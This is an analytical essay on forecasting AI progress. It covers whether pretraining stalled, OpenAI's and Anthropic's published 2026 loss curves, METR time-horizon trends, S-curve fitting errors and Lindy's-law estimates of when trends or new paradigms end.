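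*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if AI is not the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, a given amount of research must be producing more progress than before, unless hiring or the compute for experiments also grew faster. An earlier version of the post gave RL as an example of what might have made progress easier. We would expect research to produce more progress on the steep part of a new method's S-curve, so this explanation would make the speed-up further evidence for the importance of reasoning models. If AI is the main cause, the speed-up is better evidence of a feedback loop than of a new paradigm, since AI can speed up work on every method at once.

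The third premise of the S-curve view is that new paradigms have so far arrived in time to keep growth going. Reasoning models meet the strict criterion for a new paradigm, and growth did speed up after they appeared. There is much less evidence that growth would have stopped without them, because ordinary models were still improving by about 11 points a year on the ECI when they appeared, much as transistor computers were still improving when the integrated circuit arrived. This is also a single case, and the index can't show how ordinary models would have progressed if nobody had found a way to train reasoning.

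## Had pretraining really stopped paying off?

If reasoning models took over from pretraining, as the S-curve view suggests, the gains from pretraining should have flattened first. In late 2024 many people in the industry thought they had. Two years later, OpenAI published loss figures for its base models. The losses had barely fallen between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, but in early 2026 they began falling again, much faster than before.

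### The case for a slowdown

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the newest large models were disappointing the companies that built them. The columnist Parmy Olson collected these reports in the Taipei Times. Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI's Orion model was not much better at coding than GPT-4. Google was reportedly getting only small improvements from Gemini, and Anthropic was reportedly late with a new Claude model. Executives at all three companies had told Olson that AI wasn't plateauing, but Olson gave this little weight because they would say so regardless.

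Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to popularise building ever larger models, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an age of discovery. In a talk that December, he said that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so developers would run out of new text for pretraining. A year later he dated the age of scaling to 2020 to 2025 instead, but still thought it was over. Olson saw the slowdown as the top of an S-curve, after which a technology tends to change direction, and mentioned o1 as one of the new directions.

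OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model at the time, and developers paid 30 times as much per input token as they did for GPT-4o. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer interface in July because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did about as well on many tasks.

None of this settles whether pretraining had stopped working. In published experiments, pretraining loss roughly follows the formula

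loss = E + a / C^b

where C is compute, E is the floor that no predictor could get below, and a and b are constants. With a typical b of 0.15, ten times the compute removes 29% of the distance to the floor. A company might be disappointed because its loss had fallen by less than the formula predicts, which would mean that scaling was failing. Or the loss might have fallen exactly as predicted, and the resulting model just wasn't useful enough to justify the price. The reports in 2024 were nearly all about usefulness, and outsiders had almost no loss figures to check.

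GPT-4.5's later scores suggest that larger pretraining runs still improved models, but less efficiently than RL. The model scores ten points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, without any reasoning training. Some of that gain probably came from better post-training, but the larger pretraining run evidently helped too. o1 had already made a larger gain with no change in loss, probably with a small fraction of the compute. In early 2025, OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to concentrate on RL even if pretraining was working as well as ever.

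### What OpenAI published

In November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Raising e to the power of −loss converts a loss into an average probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. A few low probabilities lower this mean sharply. A model that gives 99% to one correct token and 16% to the next has a geometric mean of only about 40%. The reciprocal, e^loss, is the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

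| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 2.4 |
| Model with new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 |

These small differences in loss compound over a long text. For 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct sequence about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does, because its loss is 0.15 lower per token, which adds up to 15, and e^15 is about 3.3 million.

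Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the average probability reaches one half, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, pointed out in response to the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

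OpenAI's progress was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and then by only about 0.01 over the two years to o3. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that there was still little difference by GPT-5.2, in December 2025. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but OpenAI soon went back to cheaper models with higher losses. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. GPT-5.5, released that April, only got back to about GPT-4.5's level, but later models went below 0.8.

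The flat stretch is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost exactly the same loss, so OpenAI probably built all three on the same base model or on very similar ones. If so, OpenAI was working on something other than pretraining during that period, and the three models don't count as three failed attempts to improve it.

### Why did the loss start falling faster?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the models' losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet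 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The estimate is uncertain because the later line covers less than a year of models and the earlier one averages a steep drop and a long flat period.

One explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. Greg Brockman, the company's president, has described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use a large stock of chips that earlier runs had not needed. By outside estimates, the largest runs take three to four months, and about five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, so there was enough time for another large run. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but considers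 it the leading explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how such a catch-up could work if companies agreed not to lower pretraining loss below a set limit. Researchers would keep finding better methods, which would accumulate unused, and a company that dropped the limit could then improve very quickly. A company that fails to complete large runs for technical reasons would build up the same kind of backlog.

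If this is right, the underlying pace of research changed much less than METR's two lines suggest. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averaged about 0.04 a year between GPT-4's release and November 2026, which is about twice the rate before 2026 and about a quarter of the rate since.

AI might also have helped OpenAI's researchers find better methods or test them sooner, though this is more plausible for the later models than for the start of the speed-up. A developer has to choose most of its methods before a months-long training run, so much of the research behind the first improved models must date from 2025, when AI agents were less capable. Pachocki also seems to expect the largest effect in the future. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

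### Could it be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the shape of the curve. The test text is all code, and developers now train models on more code than before. A model can get better at predicting code just because it has seen more of it, without getting better at predicting anything else.

Ivanov checked whether the choice of text affects the results for the 19 open models described earlier. He measured their losses on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly across models, and his estimate of progress at a fixed loss hardly depended on which one he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI. If OpenAI changed its mixture of training data sharply in early 2026, its losses on code and on other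 text could have diverged.

Another possible distortion affects the flat stretch instead. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can fit more characters into one token, which makes each token harder to predict. If the new tokens were 10% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.82 in GPT-4's units, and the apparent pause would hide a substantial improvement. We don't know how much the length changed on this code, and correcting GPT-4o's loss wouldn't remove the later speed-up.

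OpenAI also admits that it tested on only a small amount of text. Even so, Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact, and that doubt seems justified. The speed-up coincides with new pretraining runs that people at OpenAI had described independently of the chart, and a model near the bottom of the curve produced new mathematics. But RL also contributed to the mathematical results, so we can't use them to work out how much of the fall in loss is real.

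More measurements could help tell these explanations apart. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of methods and spare chips. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster. If the main cause was extra code in the training data, OpenAI's losses on ordinary prose should have changed much less in early 2026, which the company could check now with models it already has.

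### The capability indices did not bend

Techkoll describes a research note of 5 December 2026 in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. A sudden improvement in loss should also appear in these scores, because a better base model should be more capable.

METR suggests that capability depends on both the base model and how well a model uses additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Models can use as many tokens as they need on both indices, so the indices reflect the two factors together. OpenAI's models seem to have relied on these factors in different proportions over time. In 2024 and 2025, capability could rise quickly while the loss stayed flat, because the models were getting better at using tokens. In 2026, a better base model could have supplied more of the gain.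 METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

For the total to stay on a straight line, gains from better use of tokens must have shrunk at about the same time as gains from pretraining grew. That would be a coincidence if the two were independent, but they compete for the same researchers and chips. A company that moves resources from improving token use to pretraining could easily slow down progress on the first and speed up progress on the second.

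The sizes of the changes in loss and in benchmark scores are harder to reconcile. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year, but the frontier on the public index has been rising by about 15. Even if better post-training accounted for half of GPT-4.5's advantage, the figure would be 28. Either a given improvement in loss now adds much less capability than it did in early 2025, or some of the recent fall reflects skills that the benchmarks don't test, such as predicting OpenAI's own style of code. This comparison rests on only two models, but it is a reason not to conclude that AI progress sped up sevenfold.

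### Anthropic's curve

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses, from Claude 1 to unreleased models. The figures are far lower than OpenAI's, at 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.250 for Claude Fable 5, but this doesn't show that Claude's base models are better, because the companies test on different text and, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word. If a model gives a word a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.92 when the word is a single token. If the tokenizer splits the word in two and the second half is certain given the first, the average loss per token is 0.46. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can therefore be compared.

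METR later added an assessment of Anthropic's curve to its analysis. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly due to OpenAI's loss being fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The trend continues in the unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that the newest of them, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2.

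If pretraining as a method had reached its limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too. The standstill therefore seems specific to OpenAI, much as the supposed limits of disk-drive heads differed between manufacturers in Christensen's research. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet do all have the same loss, but probably because they share a base model or have very similar ones, as with GPT-4o and o3.

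Anthropic's curve is less useful for testing Ord's worry. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, both companies measure loss on their own code. Both curves would fall faster if both companies increased the share of code in training.

Kaplan thinks loss is a good research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a shared limit on AI development. Loss doesn't capture the gains from RL, and a company could manipulate its figures by changing how it trains its models or formats the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

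### Dates are not compute

Both companies plot loss against time, so neither curve shows how much pretraining improves for a given amount of compute. A flat stretch could mean that a company used much more compute for pretraining without lowering the loss, or that it didn't use more. By gw's account, OpenAI didn't use more, in which case the flat stretch is almost no evidence about diminishing returns. Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining isn't plateauing, but would still like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis.

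We can't calculate the returns from the losses either, because nobody knows the floor. The table uses the formula from the start of this section, with b = 0.15, to show how much more effective compute it would take to reduce the loss from 0.91 to 0.76. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so using ten times as many chips counts the same as making the methods ten times as efficient.

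| Assumed floor | Distance to the floor at 0.91 | Distance at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | about 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | about 21-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | about 82-fold |

The value of b for OpenAI's code is also unknown, so these are illustrations, not estimates. They show that the same curve fits both a method with plenty of room left to improve and one that has already covered half the distance from GPT-4 to its floor. Pachocki evidently thinks the floor is below 0.68, since he expects models to reach that value, but he lists the unknown floor as one of the difficulties with his proposal.

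Anthropic has given the best clue to how much of the improvement came from methods. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Part of his evidence is that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, says that many took far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models used at most about five times as much compute as a model three years older. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth that Redwood Research cited for leading models, they would have used about 90 times as much.

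Researchers still need compute to test ideas for better methods, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developing a better method therefore takes more compute than the final model's training run alone. Kaplan's claim is also about capability in general, including RL, and Anthropic hasn't said how much of the improvement in its losses came from methods alone.

### A method that recovered

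Whatever the cause, OpenAI's pretraining improved again after almost three years of very little progress, and no new paradigm replaced it. An S-curve fitted to OpenAI's losses at the end of 2025 would have had a ceiling close to 0.9. Gas-discharge lamps, which regained their lead after nearly 20 years without improvement, would have misled a forecaster in the same way.

This weakens the S-curve view's second premise, that every paradigm flattens as RL on a fixed model does. Pretraining must flatten eventually, because its loss has a floor, but the published data don't show that it has begun to. RL may therefore have taken over in 2024 because it was the cheaper way to improve a model at the time, rather than because pretraining had flattened, and the attention RL received may have prolonged the pause in pretraining. Raschka says that pretraining had become boring, while most of the attention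 went to RL and to the software that lets models work as agents. He expects some future gains to come from unexciting work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Including more code would also lower a loss measured on code, so it could be both a real improvement and part of the distortion that Ord suspects.

Pretraining and RL can also improve each other's results. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with better pretraining gained more from the same amount of RL and levelled off at a higher score. If this holds for frontier models, the lower losses of 2026 will let the next round of RL level off higher too, and capability scores don't yet show the full benefit. Larsen and colleagues are less sure that RL still needs better base models. They think further post-training of existing ones could plausibly produce an AI that does research better than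 any human.

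## Can anyone tell from the data when a curve will flatten?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's pretraining losses appeared to have reached a limit, but a few months later they were falling quickly again. It is just as easy to mistake the early part of an S-curve for growth without a limit. Both mistakes happen because measurements from the lower part of a logistic curve contain very little information about its ceiling.

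### Small errors and large ceilings

An exponential that matches a logistic curve at the start is only 11% higher when the logistic reaches 10% of its ceiling, according to Modis's formula f/(1 − f). In practice the two are even harder to tell apart, because someone fitting an exponential can hide most of the gap by choosing a slightly lower growth rate.

Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000 and three measurements at equal intervals give 27.03, 52.63 and 100. Three equally spaced points determine the ceiling L of a logistic curve exactly:

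1/L = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

where each u is 1 divided by the measurement. The table shows how the answer changes if the last measurement is slightly wrong.

| Last measurement | Error | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | −5% | 335 |
| 98 | −2% | 556 |
| 100 | none | 1,000 |
| 102 | +2% | about 5,000 |
| 105 | +5% | none, as growth looks faster than exponential |

Later measurements are much more useful. If the three points are 500, 667 and 800, the same 5% errors give ceilings of 828 and 1,455. More points also help, because some of the errors cancel out.

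Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to find out how much of the curve a forecaster needs. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives an example from their results. If the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to about 10%, the fitted ceiling is accurate to about 20%, with 95% confidence. But growth begins to slow at the halfway point, so a forecaster gets a usable ceiling only when the slowdown is about to show anyway. The ScaleRL forecast did better partly because the run had already made most of its gain.

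The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, but his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known test case in AI is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled people to attempt most of them. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and for each model the researchers fitted

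chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, a model succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. This is a logistic curve too, but it describes a single model across tasks of different lengths. It doesn't imply that progress over time follows an S-curve.

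The horizon rose from two seconds for 2019's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this rate continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

But equal multiples on this scale aren't equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on a later set of 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. However, models that improved steadily would seem to speed up across the easy stretch and slow down afterwards, and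 someone could mistake that slowdown for the top of an S-curve.

### A turning point in June 2025

In 2025, METR fitted a sigmoid to its own data and found a turning point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted one to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). Their turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. A sigmoid's turning point is at half its ceiling. o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes that August, so their curve implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

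Ge and colleagues had a few newer models to work with, but they also measured error differently from METR. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% error for o3 counts over a thousand times as much as a tenfold error for GPT-2. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models and makes little use of the long exponential record before them. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR hadn't tried to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to.

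They also fitted a second model, which is close to the S-curve view of AI progress:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and reasoning ability counts only for reasoning models. The fitted inflection points, where growth starts to slow, were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Reasoning kept overall growth going after base ability levelled off, but the model predicts that growth will end unless there is another source of improvement.

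Ge and colleagues support this with a proof for a simpler case, the product of several evenly spaced logistic curves. This product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off. A logistic curve with a steepness of 1 has a growth rate of 1 − f, where f is the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. The growth rates of multiplied curves add up, so a product of five starts at a rate of 5 and loses about one unit as each curve is completed. On a logarithmic scale, such a product can slow down but never speed up. METR's horizons seem to have sped up around 2024, so the simple case doesn't describe them. The fitted model can speed up, but only because it adds 1 to reasoning before multiplying.

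### What the next models scored

The four-hour ceiling was already too low when the paper appeared on 9 February 2026. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR had published a horizon of about five hours in December for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15. METR added GPT-5.2 five days before the paper appeared, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as about 5.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the paper, at 14.5 hours, which METR later corrected to about 12. An early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours in May.

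The two-part model lasted longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and only then flattened. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So neither fitted plateau has appeared, though Ge and colleagues described theirs as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast and considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

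Extending the exponential has also led to poor forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is well above the first forecast and well below the second. The tasks have changed, and the year isn't quite over, but even someone who works at METR had trouble judging the pace ten months ahead.

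### Running out of long tasks

METR's tests had become too easy to measure the best models well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The 95% interval for its time horizon therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) explained that the results were becoming more sensitive to how researchers analysed them. Correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this collection are unreliable.

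On a test like this, a real plateau could go unnoticed, and another doubling of the horizon would be equally hard to see. Models with true horizons of 30 and 100 hours would solve nearly the same tasks, so their measured horizons would depend mostly on a few difficult tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If METR had given its harder tasks to stronger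 people, for example, the long tasks would be longer than they seem, and the recent horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

Task length may stop being a good measure of ability for very long tasks. Cotra notes that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can usually split a project that lasts months. If an agent could reliably complete any 80-hour task, it might complete much longer projects by dividing them up. Its time horizon would then rise sharply with little change in its underlying ability. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

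### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranked the February sigmoid first in a list of forecasts that called a levelling-off too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. Alexander chose only forecasts that failed, so the list doesn't show how often such predictions are wrong, and his essay also includes the airspeed record, which did level off. But the examples do show that knowing a trend must end someday doesn't help much in predicting when.

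When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander suggests expecting it to last about as long again as it already has. This is known as Lindy's law. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life, when it is a years old. If T is its total lifetime, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another s years if a/T is no more than a/(a + s), and the probability of that is a/(a + s). Therefore

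chance of ending within s years = s / (a + s)

Alexander starts the trend in 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within another seven is one half. (He says that a trend lasts this long on average, but it has to be the median, because the average remaining lifetime under this formula is infinite.)

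The formula is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI. The exponent of 1 comes from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful because people pay most attention to a trend while it is growing impressively. With an exponent of 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. Some things also become more likely to end as they age. Nobody expects an 80-year-old to live for another 80 years, and a trend that depends on multiplying spending gets closer to the limit of available money every year.

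The choice of start date makes an even bigger difference:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 55% | 79% |

Alexander also states the rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape. AI progress seems to have sped up in 2024, so the last row applies under this version. But the next change of shape could be another speed-up, so 55% wouldn't be the chance of a plateau.

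The 22% therefore shouldn't be given much weight. The rule is more useful as a reason to distrust any forecast that puts the turning point close to the date of the analysis without explaining why. A trend is unlikely to bend just when someone fits a curve to it, and the bias towards low ceilings makes such forecasts likely even when the trend hasn't changed.

### Benchmarks and research work

A forecaster can get the shape of a trend right and still be wrong about what it means. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their models perform in the companies' own work. METR hadn't measured the newest models, so their horizons were inferred from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41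 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that the estimate was about 12 minutes.

Part of the 33-fold gap may come from whose time is measured, since METR mostly times people who are new to a task. When Kwa and colleagues tested real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's figure reflects the time its own researchers would need, this difference alone could explain much of the gap.

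The 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, for example because necessary information is missing, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a β of 0.86, the longest tasks it can do at that rate are a fifth as long as those it can do at 80%. If a fifth or more of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

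Even so, other evidence suggests that the benchmark tasks are easier than real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. RL works best when a program can check the answer, so its gains would plausibly appear first, and most strongly, on the kind of task that METR can score automatically.

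A constant gap would only delay progress on real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but were improving on them at a similar rate, which would fit a delay. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, benchmark results could keep growing exponentially while progress in research work is much slower. However, this is four months of data from a single company, and researchers may have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

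### When it helps to know the mechanism

Alexander recommends Lindy's law only when nobody understands the process, and would rather have a model of what drives it. In his example of an epidemic, a forecaster who knows how quickly the disease spreads and how many people are susceptible can predict when cases will level off long before they start to slow. The number of susceptible people sets the ceiling, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it from the early cases.

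Measurement error affects a forecast much less when the forecaster already knows the curve's ceiling and growth rate. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, a 5% error in the third measurement could leave the fitted curve with no ceiling. If both values are known, the same error moves the predicted midpoint by less than a tenth of the interval between measurements.

Modis similarly wants a reason to expect an S-curve before he fits one, preferably something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource. AI capability as a whole has no obvious equivalent, and nobody has an independent way to measure its ceiling. But people can estimate the limits of some of its inputs. For example, once RL takes up most of a company's training compute, RL compute can't grow much faster than the total, even if every chart of RL results so far is a straight line. The forecast that horizons would grow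 more slowly from 2026 or 2027 relies on this kind of reasoning. It includes a date and a cause, so later data can show whether it was wrong, and a company could check the cause in its own accounts.

By November 2026 that slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's time horizons, though it still has a year to do so. Even if the forecast is right about RL, the overall trend can continue because of something the forecast left out, such as the recovery in OpenAI's pretraining. Knowing the mechanism therefore gives better predictions than curve fitting when the limiting resource can be measured and nothing can replace it. Those conditions roughly hold for a training run with a fixed model, recipe and set of problems, but much less so for a company that can change all three.

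When marketing managers asked Modis what would happen to a forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had launched many during the years covered by the data, so the forecast already allowed for more of them. METR's exponential likewise covers years in which developers found new ways to improve their models, and extending it assumes that they will keep finding them. Ge and colleagues interpret it the same way, and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

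## Will another new method arrive when it is needed?

The fourth premise of the S-curve view is that new methods will keep arriving in time to sustain growth. That depends on how quickly researchers find them and how large an advance the field needs. People who disagree about the premise are often thinking of advances of very different sizes.

### How large an advance?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander replies to people who think human-level AI must be far away because language models can never reach it. He lists the landmark discoveries that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He then applies Lindy's law to the nine years since the transformer,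 and estimates a 25% chance of another advance as large as the transformer within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

The same formula, s/(a + s), gives very different results for advances of other sizes. Here a is the number of years between the last advance of that size and 2026, and s is three years.

| An advance as large as | Year of the last one | Chance of another within three years |
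|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 25% |
| Chatbots | 2022 | 43% |
| Reasoning | 2024 | 60% |

Alexander chose the transformer because his opponents think human-level AI needs an advance that big. The S-curve view doesn't require one that large. If reasoning was enough to keep growth going in 2024, another advance of that size might be enough next time, which would make the last row of the table the relevant one.

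I wouldn't put much weight on the 60%, though. Lists like this include more advances from recent years, because people remember them and don't yet know which will turn out to be minor. Counting advances doesn't give a reliable estimate either, because the result depends on the period chosen. If neural networks, deep learning and the transformer were equally important, the field has had three such advances in about 70 years, and a constant rate would give a 12% chance of another within three years. Counting only the two advances in the 16 years since 2010 gives 31%.

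### The AI winters

Alexander's list has a gap of 43 years, from 1967 to 2010. The gap includes both AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed, usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Most researchers had turned away from neural networks by about 1971, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. They preferred to write rules by hand. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. This approach left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words, but nothing much better replaced it for decades.

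Optimists reply that progress in computer chess barely slowed during the winters. During those winters, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in 1977, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

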